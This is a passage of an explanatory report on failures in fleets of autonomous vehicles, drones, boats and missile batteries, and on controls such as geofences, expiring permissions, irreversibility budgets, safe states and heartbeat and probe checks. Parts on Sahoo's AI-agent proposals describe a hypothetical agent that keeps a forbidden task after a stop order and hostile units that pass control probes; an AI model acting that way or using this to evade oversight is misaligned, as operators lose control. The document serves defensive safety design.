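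FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) points out that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause five months later. According to an unofficial explanation in a Chinese technology column, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, and each then followed its "minimum-risk strategy", which was to stop where it was. Customer service told one passenger that the problem was a network fault, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

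If the column is right, every car did what its designers intended. Stopping is sensible for one car that has lost contact, but about a hundred cars stopped on ring roads and other main roads, causing traffic jams and several rear-end collisions. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries. In one car, the passenger read on the screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, waited ten, pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and then got out and left. Apollo Go seems to have planned its rescue service for single breakdowns.

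Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day. National regulators then stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). They resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). Cars returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan in early August, after about four months, but users in one of the districts could order a car and wait a long time without getting one. On 16 June, officials finished drafting a mandatory national standard that would require an automated car to handle a failure of communications or remote assistance with its own onboard system. Designers decide before launch what the vehicle should do in that situation.

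### A drone show in too much wind

The best-documented case is a light show over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour on 14 July 2023, when 427 of 500 small drones ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the flight almost second by second in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). One pilot directed all 500 drones from a laptop while a copilot watched the sky. Each drone flew its own pre-programmed path, which came within about 1.5 metres of its neighbours, and had no sensors for avoiding them.

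| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the order to launch. |
| about 18:30:40 | The console shows errors for 45 drones. |
| 18:31:11 | The drones set off for the show area on schedule. By now about 120 have been out of position. |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but has not selected which drones should receive the order. |
| 18:31:48 | A second order to hold reaches every connected drone. |
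| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The console loses contact with almost 400 drones. |

Wind triggered the failure. The drones could cope with winds of up to 8 metres per second, but the wind exceeded that within about 20 seconds of the launch order. It rose to 18.5 metres per second as they moved out over the harbour. The manufacturer's analysis found that up to 397 drones were out of position at the same time. Some in the upper layers then dropped onto those below, and at least 11 crossed the boundary that the pilot had set around the show.

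The pilot had few good options by then. Ordering all the drones back to the launch site would probably have caused many more collisions, because they could not detect each other. Holding position looked safer, and the drones received that order. But their motors weren't powerful enough to hold position against the wind and stay up, so they sank towards the water. When contact was lost, the console still showed most of them as holding position. It correctly showed which order they were following, but not whether they could carry it out.

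A recent software update had added better wind information to the top right corner of the same screen, but neither pilot knew about it, and no alarm sounded when the wind passed the limit. The pilot later said that seeing the reading would probably have led to an early end to the show. The ATSB did not list the missing alarm as a cause because the crew did not know the display existed, and investigators could not tell whether an alarm would have helped them understand it.

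The crew had also launched without knowing the wind at show height. Their last reading, taken at ground level 13 minutes earlier, was 7 metres per second. The pilot pointed out that the wind would be stronger higher up, but then had to deal with other tasks. Moving the show clear of a boat's mast took 18 of the last 30 minutes, although the ATSB estimated that someone familiar with the procedure would have needed about five. The copilot was out of practice, so the pilot was also doing some of the copilot's work. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch.

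The last working drone landed less than ten minutes after the launch order. Divers later recovered 236 of the 427 drones from the harbour. The operating company now assigns two fully approved pilots to every show and sends up single drones to measure the wind. It has also added several points during the launch at which the crew must decide whether to continue. The ATSB recommended a wind alarm to the manufacturer, which was considering it.

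In 2026 the Vivid Sydney festival cancelled its drone show after drones crashed onto a wharf. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* described "cascading failures". The Melbourne crash would have looked much the same from the shore, although most of those drones failed because of the wind, not because other drones had failed.

### Robotaxis that asked for help at the same time

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting for an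 answer added to the congestion.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts more than 1,500 stalled Waymo cars. Fortune (2025) put the company's entire San Francisco fleet at "hundreds", so the SFCTA may have counted stops rather than separate cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which may have made remote help harder.

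The cars did not depend on each other for directions or data, but they shared a limited number of human helpers, so each request lengthened the wait for the next car. Waymo could no longer answer its cars one at a time, but it could still give an order to the whole fleet. It told the cars to pull over and park so that staff could bring them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts, so that they need less confirmation. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote worker supervises. Without that ratio, outsiders can't judge how large a surge the new arrangements could handle.

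### A stalled boat and a moving one

In July 2025, a month before the Starlink outage, a drone boat stalled during another US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported it in August 2025. The two boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

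A single anonymous source with direct knowledge of the matter attributed both accidents to a mix of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomous steering software. The Navy declined to comment. If the account is correct, the collision shows a risk of mixed fleets like those the Pentagon now wants one person to direct. A boat's own controls and the software that commands it may come from different companies, and they can fail to work together even when each works on its own.

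Unlike the robots in Bjerknes and Winfield's laboratory experiment, which steered round a dead neighbour with little delay, the second boat did not steer round the stalled one. The operators did not stop it in time, and it is not known whether they saw the danger coming. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomous software for some of the vessels, but nobody has said publicly that its software was at fault.

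### Patriot batteries and an order with an unintended effect

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Each battery has a radar, launchers and, unlike the drones in the other cases, a crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In automatic mode, a battery fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless a person stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States deployed up to 40 of these batteries and four allies deployed another 22, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions through the same skies. The batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even an error that occurred, say, once in a million observations was likely to happen.

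On the night of 22 March 2003 (early on 23 March in Kuwait), a battery classified a returning British Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The device that identified the aircraft as friendly had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery's software used very broad criteria for recognising such missiles. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a limited picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

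According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders responded by putting launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready, though batteries could stay in automatic mode. Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile found no ballistic missile, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

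The officer had control of the launchers but did not know or had forgotten what the order would do in that mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, considered it unwarranted because crews had done what they were trained to do. His earlier paper, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), traces the accidents to known classification errors that training courses did not cover, inexperienced staff in key positions, and a culture of trusting the system without question. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how far crews were trained to trust the system, which supports that part of his explanation.

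After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army also added checks on decisions to fire and trained crews to question the system's classifications, though Hawley found that their training had not become much longer.

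A more recent shootdown suggests that extra checks are not enough if nobody uses them in time. When a US Navy cruiser shot down a Navy jet in December 2024, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". According to the investigation described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

### Which failures spread and which struck together

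Most of the cases belong under more than one heading.

| Case | Common cause | Cascade | Failure of display or staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink outage | Yes, one satellite network | None reported | None reported |
| Wuhan robotaxis | Probably, a lost cloud connection | None reported between robotaxis | Rescue staff were slow to arrive |
| Melbourne drones | Yes, wind | Some, through collisions | Yes, an unnoticed wind reading and an overloaded pilot |
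| San Francisco robotaxis | Yes, a power cut | Indirect, through the queue for human help | Yes, too few staff for the surge |
| Drone-boat collision | Not established | Yes, from one boat to another | Human error, details unknown |
| Patriot shootdowns | Shared software and training, but separate errors | No | Yes, the main failure |

In the only clear cascade without a larger shared cause, the failure spread once, from one boat to another. In Melbourne, collisions brought down some drones that might otherwise have kept flying, but the ATSB did not determine how many. San Francisco is harder to classify. The power cut affected many cars at once, and the backlog then delayed cars that might have needed only a few seconds of human attention. This was a cascade if a shared queue counts as a connection between units.

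Isolating the first faulty unit would not have prevented any of the four largest stoppages. The operators needed a second link, earlier warning of a shared problem, or an order that all units could safely follow at the same time. Adding more drones or cars of the same kind would have made most of these incidents larger.

These cases do not show that cascades are rare. Robotaxis and show drones mostly follow their own routes, so they had little opportunity to overload each other with extra work, pass on false reports or treat each other as suspect. Military groups that divide up tasks and share data would have more opportunity. The published cases are also a poor sample, because the Defense Science Board's full report is classified and most of what is known about the drone boats comes from leaked documents and unnamed people. Loizos (2025) reports in *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in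 tests and combat, WSJ reports* that more than a dozen other drone boats failed in a Navy exercise in May 2025, but too little is public to say whether they failed together or in sequence.

No one can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because militaries and companies do not publish how many comparable missions went well. A clean record can also be misleading. The Melbourne pilot had flown more than 30 shows without an incident. If each show had carried a 5% chance of a mass failure, 30 clean shows in a row would still have happened about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

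None of the six groups is known to have contained a hostile unit, so the cases can't show how quickly an operator would recognise one. The Melbourne case gives some idea of how hard that would be. The ATSB ruled out false navigation signals by comparing the positions on the console with footage from cameras around the harbour, and it checked the console recording for orders that neither the pilot nor the drones' safety software had given. The pilot could make neither check in the roughly two and a quarter minutes between the launch order and the loss of most of the group.

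## Rules and limits fixed before launch

The Melbourne pilot had very little time to react, and an operator whose radio link has failed can't react at all. A unit that nobody can reach follows only the rules it already has. Before launch, a commander can limit where each unit goes, how long it operates and what it does, and choose how it behaves if it loses contact. US policy requires some of these limits for weapons but leaves most of the detail to designers and commanders.

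### What US policy requires

The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

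Both kinds must complete an engagement within the timeframe and geographic area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a leader drone or a planning agent can't supply that input. If the link is down, no person can supply it either, and the weapon must end the engagement. But the clause applies only when the weapon can't keep within its limits, so a weapon that loses contact while still inside them may continue.

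The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would engage only targets an authorised person had already selected if communications were degraded or lost. The 2023 version has no such clause. It mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure, along with jamming, coding errors and cyber-attacks.

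The omission makes little formal difference, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still covers only weapons meant to engage targets an operator has selected. But that definition depends on how people intend to use the weapon. Just Security, a law and policy website, observed in July 2026 that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The 2012 clause required such weapons to have a technical barrier that would have worked even without a communications link.

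The directive also aims to minimise *unintended engagements*, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. It defines "minimise" as reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and explicitly rules out reading the word as never engaging targets. The directive therefore doesn't oblige a weapon to stop whenever it loses contact.

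Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Some defensive weapons are exempt if an operator supervises them and can step in before they do unacceptable damage, but the operator can't step in if the link is lost. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so the commander of the twelve surveillance drones would have to set their limits.

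### The overdue rewrite

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. The deadlines Vincent lists from the Pentagon's 30 November memo on its new Autonomous Warfare Command include guidance to the joint force by 4 December, but no new directive.

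The content of the update is therefore known only in outline. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive is on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for faster adoption of AI with fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. An operator cannot monitor or correct a unit that is out of contact, and the memorandum has no rule for that case. The new directive could restore the 2012 clause, loosen the limits on time and area, or leave both unchanged.

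Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire and warned that foreign adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. The United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after such an incident. The warning applies to loss of contact, because an enemy who knows how a unit behaves when jammed can trigger that behaviour at will by jamming it.

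### NATO and the United Nations

NATO issued its principles for the responsible use of AI in defence in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. One of them, *governability*, calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The US directive contains an almost identical principle. A unit that nobody can reach can be disengaged or deactivated only by an onboard mechanism that works by itself.

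No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A UN expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) had supported the prohibitions in the group's draft and urged states not to weaken the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon. The review conference of the UN's conventional-weapons convention ended in Geneva on 21 November. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

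Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds a gap in the expert group's text that would carry over into a treaty based on it. The text covers human control before and during deployment, but once someone jams a drone, only what people entered before launch still has an effect.

### Limits on area, time and action

Engineers usually enforce an area limit with a *geofence*, a boundary stored in the unit's navigation software. The unit compares its position with the boundary and turns back before crossing it. This works without a radio link but requires a correct position. A counterfeit navigation signal can lead a drone out of the permitted area while its software calculates that it is still inside.

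Onboard motion sensors provide a second estimate of position, which can expose the mismatch. The error in that estimate grows with time, though, so the usable area has to shrink. For example, if a drone is patrolling a sector 2 km wide when its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, its own estimate might drift by up to 20 metres a minute. After ten minutes it may be 200 metres off, so the drone must stay at least 200 metres inside the boundary. After 50 minutes the margin is a kilometre on each side, and no estimated position guarantees that the drone is inside the sector. By then it should have switched to its default for lost contact. Wind can also push a drone across a geofence. In Melbourne, at least 11 drones crossed the pilot's boundary this way.

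A time limit is easier to enforce, because it needs only a clock. A clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by only about 0.14 seconds in two hours. The clock should count from launch and ignore the time in satellite signals, which an adversary can falsify. A time limit also restricts distance. In still air, a drone that flies at 15 metres per second and has ten minutes left can get no more than 9 km from its current position. The battery sets a final time limit that even an intruder with full control of the software can't extend.

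Limits on actions work best as a list of what a unit may do, since nobody can foresee everything it should not do. A surveillance drone might have permission to fly, film, relay messages and land at three named sites. For a weapon, the list must also cover targets, and its wording affects which choices are left to the weapon. Under the US directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group" that an operator can select, but a model of tank is not. A weapon sent against the formation can attack only vehicles that a person has chosen, whereas one sent against the model must classify every vehicle it meets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a similar distinction about the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, whose operators had "selected a target category, not a victim".

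If one program both plans a drone's actions and checks them against the limits, a single fault can disable both. Designers can put the check in a separate component between the planner and the motors, radio or weapon. Sahoo similarly proposes enforcing restrictions outside the part of an AI agent that makes its decisions. The US directive requires protection against tampering in proportion to the harm an intruder could cause. Even with these measures, only physical limits, such as a small battery or the absence of a weapon, are sure to hold on a captured unit.

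### Permissions that expire

A two-hour limit still lets a drone carry on for almost two hours if it loses contact just after take-off. A commander can shorten that time by making some permissions expire unless the operator renews them. The drone measures the time since the last valid renewal on its own clock, so a permission can expire without anyone having to contact the drone.

Renewals need a digital signature and a serial number, so nobody can forge one or reuse an old one. Other drones can then relay them safely. A hostile relay could withhold a renewal, but that would only make the next drone's limits stricter.

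The hard choice is how long a permission should last. Suppose the console renews every drone's permission once a minute and 10% of the messages go missing at random. If a permission lapses after two missed renewals in a row, the group of twelve will have about 13 needless lapses in a two-hour mission. If it lapses after five, there will be a needless lapse in only about one mission in 77, but a drone that is cut off can keep using its permission for about three minutes longer, enough to fly another 2.7 km at 15 metres per second. Real losses come in clusters, because a drone behind a ridge misses every message until it comes out. Needless lapses would therefore be more frequent than calculated here, and designers need records of radio contact over similar terrain to choose well.

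Sahoo proposes a version for AI agents in which each agent sends the operator a summary of its state at scheduled checkpoints. An agent that misses a checkpoint, or gets no confirmation, may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. The paper's eight-drone scenario has a checkpoint every 15 minutes, so a drone cut off just after one could keep its full permissions for almost that long. That delay would be hard to defend for any system that could injure someone, though it would be acceptable for a drone filming a river.

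### Irreversibility budgets

A unit can stay within its area, its time and its list of actions and still do serious harm through many small steps. Sahoo's answer is an *irreversibility budget*, a cap on the total of hard-to-undo actions that a unit may take before a human must authorise more. Each action *a* has a score, ι(*a*), between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions that are harder to undo. The running total after *t* actions is

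I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total reaches the budget, which the commander sets, the agent pauses until a human re-authorises it. A second cap applies to the sum of all the units' totals:

I_group(t) = I₁(t) + I₂(t) + … + I_M(t)

where M is the number of units.

The twelve surveillance drones show why the second cap is necessary. Suppose they can send reports straight to a distant headquarters, which may act on them at once. Nobody can unsend a report, so each report has a score of 0.2. Every drone has a budget of 2.0. If all twelve pick up the same false position from a corrupted map and each sends nine reports about it, each drone's total is 1.8, so none has to pause. But headquarters has received 108 misleading reports, for a group total of 21.6. A collective cap of 12.0 would have stopped the group after 60 reports, which is still a lot.

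In Sahoo's scenario, each of the eight drones has a budget of 5.0, and together they share a cap of 25.0. Even moving and transmitting data use some of the budget. When one drone keeps watching a false target after the commander has told it to stop, the remaining budget falls from 88% to 71% in five minutes. At that rate, the drone would pause after another 21 minutes. A budget can therefore limit a misinformed unit, but it may take a long time to do so. The figures were invented to illustrate the method and are not test results.

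The scoring also has weaknesses. No action can score more than 1, so a drone with a budget of 5.0 could take five of the most irreversible actions before it had to pause. Adding the scores also treats ten actions of 0.1 as equal to one of 1.0, even if that one could kill someone. Budgets work for limiting the accumulation of minor effects, but the gravest actions need a person's approval every time, or an outright ban.

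Sahoo's rule makes a unit pause only once its total has reached the budget, so a unit at 4.9 could take an action scored 1.0 and finish over budget at 5.9. Software can prevent this by checking before each action whether the new total would exceed the budget.

### Keeping a collective cap without communication

That check is harder for a group, because each unit has to know what the others have done. Suppose the twelve drones' total is 11.8, under the cap of 12.0. If they all read that figure at the same moment and each sends one more report, the total rises to 14.2. If the radio network fails, each drone can count only its own actions. Sahoo's eight drones could then reach 40.0 by using up their individual budgets, 60% above their collective cap.

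The simplest solution is to divide the cap before launch. Each of the twelve drones gets a share of 1.0, enough for five reports, and stops when its share is used up. Twelve working drones can't exceed 12.0 between them, however badly communications fail. The drawback is wasted capacity, because a drone over a busy road may run out in ten minutes while one over an empty field uses nothing.

A reserve reduces the waste. Each drone might start with 0.4, or 4.8 in all, while the operator's console holds the remaining 7.2 and grants more on request. The console deducts each grant from the reserve before sending it. If the message does not arrive, that part of the cap is lost, but it cannot be used twice. Drones can pass shares to one another under the same rule, where the sending drone deducts the share first. If the network splits in two, each half can use only what its members already hold.

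The console has to treat everything a silent drone held of the budget as already spent, rather than give it to the drone's neighbours as HiveMind's software does with a silent drone's search area. Drone 7 may be behind a ridge, still working and sending reports through another relay. If the software gave its unused share of 1.0 to the neighbours and drone 7 then spent it too, the group could reach 13.0. With the reserve, the group loses the use of at most 0.4 under this rule if drone 7 fell silent before it received any more, compared with up to 1.0 with equal shares.

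None of these methods can stop a hostile unit from ignoring its own counter. If three of the twelve drones are hostile, shares assigned in advance limit only the other nine. Headquarters could limit reports without relying on a drone's software by keeping its own count and disregarding any reports beyond that drone's allotment. This works because headquarters receives the reports, but for physical actions the group has to rely on what each unit carries.

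### What a unit does when it loses contact

Each unit needs a *safe state*, a default behaviour for when a permission expires or the link fails. The choice affects bystanders, the chance that an enemy captures the unit, and how much an enemy gains by jamming it. For a group of flying drones, the main options compare roughly as follows. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Default | Danger to people | Risk of capture | What an enemy gains by jamming |
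|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Low at first, higher as the battery runs down or the wind rises | Moderate, because the drone stays in a predictable place | The drone does nothing useful while the jamming lasts |
| Return | Moderate, because many drones converge on one site | Low, unless false navigation data misdirects the drone | The mission ends early, and the flight home may reveal the launch site |
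| Land | Depends on what is below | High over hostile ground | The drone is out of action, and the enemy may recover it intact |
| Continue | Low for an unarmed drone on a clear route, potentially very high for an armed one | Low to moderate, depending on the route | Little, although the operator can't correct or recall the drone |
| Power down | High in the air | High over hostile ground | The drone is out of action and probably damaged |

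The ranking depends on the type of unit. Powering down is dangerous for a drone in flight but may be the safest choice for a parked ground vehicle. The Navy's drone boats could drift for almost an hour during the Starlink outage, but drifting would be unsafe near rocks or in a shipping lane. A software agent can stop, but its last instructions may remain in other units' plans, so those instructions need an expiry time too.

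A default that is safe for one unit may be dangerous when many units follow it at once, as with the stopped robotaxis in Wuhan. If twelve drones may all lose contact together, someone has to plan a separate return height and landing spot for each before launch.

Designers can combine defaults in sequence. A drone might hold for three minutes in case the link recovers, then fly home, and land at a chosen site on the way if its battery runs low. It must start for home while it has enough battery to allow for wind. From 6 km away, the flight takes 6 minutes 40 seconds at 15 metres per second in still air, but more than 14 minutes into a headwind of 8 metres per second. A drone with only enough battery for the flight in still air could come down halfway. A fixed sequence also lets the operator estimate where a silent drone should be and keep others clear of it.

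The delay before the sequence begins affects how easily an enemy can exploit it. If drones return home after ten seconds of silence, a brief burst of jamming can end the mission. If they wait ten minutes, the enemy must jam for longer, but a drone with a real fault goes uncorrected during that time. A long wait is usually acceptable for an unarmed group, provided its area limit still works.

### Whether armed units should continue without contact

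An armed drone that returns home whenever it loses contact gives the enemy an incentive to jam it. This is the main military argument for letting it continue its mission. Both armies in Ukraine have a practical reason to build drones that use no radio link, since jamming can't turn them back. Supporters can also point out that people already accept weapons that nobody controls after launch. The US directive classes a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if the crew uses it in a way that makes it likely to find only the target they selected. On this view, a person has already made the decision, losing contact doesn't undo it, and the operators who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what it does. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports this view but rejects it.

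Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that this responsibility means little when the people who launched the weapon never saw the target. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to verify targets, and a prosecutor must show intent connected with a specific attack. When a jammed drone picks its target behind enemy lines, there may be no such intent. The drone also can't receive an order to cease fire.

The information used to decide on a launch also goes out of date. An operator who confirms that a road is clear of civilians and then loses contact can't assume it is still clear ten minutes later, because a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 840 metres in that time. The same problem applies in principle to a short-range missile, but its flight may last only seconds.

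These arguments mostly concern different situations, so they conflict less than they seem to. The military case is strongest for a weapon that loses contact shortly before it reaches a target a person has selected, while the objections are strongest for one that searches an area for a long time and picks a target from a category. The 2012 directive made this distinction for semi-autonomous weapons, which could finish an attack on a selected target but not choose a new one.

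That is a sensible minimum, but it had no expiry time of its own. A commander could add one based on how quickly people might move into the target area, perhaps a minute or two near a road and longer on the open sea. An enemy could still defeat some attacks by jamming until the time expired. Letting the weapon continue after that would prevent this, but it would endanger any civilians who had arrived since the operator last saw the area.

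## Finding out which units can still be trusted

Limits set before launch apply to every unit, whether or not it is working properly. While contact lasts, an operator can also try to find out which units can no longer be trusted. The main checks are regular "alive" signals, small test orders, comparison with neighbouring units, cryptographic proof, and cross-checks of reported data. Each misses at least one of the four kinds of compromised unit (silent, malfunctioning, misinformed and hostile), and each can raise false alarms about working units.

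### "Alive" signals with a time limit

The simplest check, used by HiveMind, is to count a unit as failed when it stops sending regular signals. According to the *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* of MAVLink, an open message format for drones, units on radio links typically send one signal a second, and a receiver treats a unit as disconnected after missing four or five signals.

Checking for a regular signal from each unit catches a silent one within seconds but doesn't explain the silence. Hostile and misinformed units will usually signal on time. A malfunctioning unit may too, because the routine that sends the signal can keep running after the rest of the software has stopped. MAVLink's guidance is therefore to avoid sending the signal from a part of the program that has no information about faults elsewhere.

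That mistake is easy to make with MAVSDK, a software library for programs that communicate with drones. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* explains that the library keeps sending signals even if the application using it has frozen. A timer, off by default, can stop the signals when the application fails to check in on time. The time limit must be at least two seconds, and the application should check in at least twice within it, because repeated late check-ins can make a working application look disconnected.

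The operator's console sends these signals too. Suppose the twelve drones are set to return home when they lose contact with the console. If the console's main program freezes but its signals continue, the drones will keep flying and wait for orders that nobody can send.

### Control probes

A *control probe* is a small, harmless order that tests whether a unit still obeys. Sahoo, who proposes the method for AI agents, suggests ordering a unit to turn a secondary sensor slightly or to report more often on a minor channel for a while. The console then checks whether the unit made the change correctly and promptly. A probe must look exactly like a routine order, or a hostile unit could obey the probes and ignore the orders that matter.

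Probes can detect a unit that still sends signals after its planning software has frozen, or one whose camera mount has jammed. Sahoo also expects probes to give early warning, reasoning that an agent will ignore minor corrections before it resists major ones, but does not test this.

A drone's acknowledgement of an order is weak evidence that it will obey. In Sahoo's scenario, the drone watching a false target acknowledges the order to stop but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. A good test order therefore has an effect that can be measured independently. If the operator orders drone 7 to climb five metres, drone 8 can confirm the climb with its own camera. But a drone receiving a counterfeit navigation signal would pass this test, because it can climb five metres even if its computed position is wrong. A hostile drone would also pass if it obeyed every order until an important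 one came.

### Comparing a unit with its neighbours

A unit's neighbours can detect faults that it can't report itself, such as a dead computer. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis simulated 20 small wheeled robots that watched each other (*Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, 2017). Each robot recorded six yes-or-no features of every other robot within a metre, such as whether it was moving or had others close by. An algorithm modelled on the immune system learned which combinations of features were common and treated rare ones as abnormal. Each robot collected these judgements for nine seconds, then the robots voted, with more than five votes needed for a verdict.

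In each run, the researchers gave one robot one of seven permanent faults while the swarm performed one of five tasks. They ran each of the 35 combinations 20 times, for ten minutes a run, and measured how much of the time the swarm identified the faulty robot. In four simple tasks, such as flocking and dispersing, the swarm identified it an average of 89% of the time for stopped wheels and for obstacle sensors that reported false obstacles or random values. The average was 55% when the front obstacle sensors detected nothing, and 32% when the sensor that locates other robots gave random errors. In the fifth task, finding resources and carrying them to a nest, the swarm identified the robot with random errors in its robot-locating sensor only 1% of the time, compared with an average of 84% for the other six faults.

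Many of the misses occurred because the fault did not change how the robot behaved. Robots searching for resources did not use the sensor that locates other robots, so breaking it made no visible difference. When a robot that couldn't detect obstacles joined a flock, its neighbours moved out of its way, which hid the fault. A drone with a broken thermal camera could likewise fly normally, and the fault could go unnoticed until the mission needed the camera.

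With no faults in the swarm, the robots classified each other correctly 97% to 99% of the time. If the twelve drones wrongly suspected each other 2% of the time, they would spend a combined 29 minutes under false suspicion over a two-hour mission. In two flocking runs, between one and five healthy robots were suspected because they had taken up to two minutes to find the flock. A drone on an unusual but legitimate task could also be wrongly suspected.

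Voting helps because single observers make many mistakes. In tests of a camera-based method in *Bugs with Features* (2025), each robot in a fault-free swarm of 40 wrongly classified an average of one to two neighbours as faulty. Observing for longer also reduces false alarms but delays detection. In a preliminary test by Tarapore and colleagues, the average time to detect a fault also rose, from 51 to 127 seconds, when the robots' clocks were out of step.

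The same team, Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019), later tried the method on seven real robots. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, they report that the robots reliably detected hardware faults in one another across three tasks, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during the run. A hostile unit would be a harder test because it could vote against healthy neighbours or falsify its reported turning rate, which partly determines one of the six features in the 2017 method. Twelve drones spread over a wide area might also never have six observers close enough to vote on any of them.

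Comparing a unit with its neighbours fails when most of the group shares a fault, as does a filter that discards extreme values. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* describes comparing a robot's behaviour with a simulation of what it should be doing instead. This method does not depend on most robots being healthy, but it needs an accurate model, and Tarapore and colleagues point out that the model may no longer apply once the robots adapt to new conditions.

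Units can also keep a running score of how well their neighbours cooperate on the radio network. In simulations described in *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025), such scores identified about 80% of malicious drones early in the run. This is less useful to an operator if many healthy drones also score badly. A drone that relays every message correctly but sends false reports about what it has filmed would keep a good score.

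### What a valid signature shows

Units can sign and number their messages, as the console does when it renews permissions. A valid signature shows that a message came from a holder of the unit's secret key and that nobody altered it on the way.

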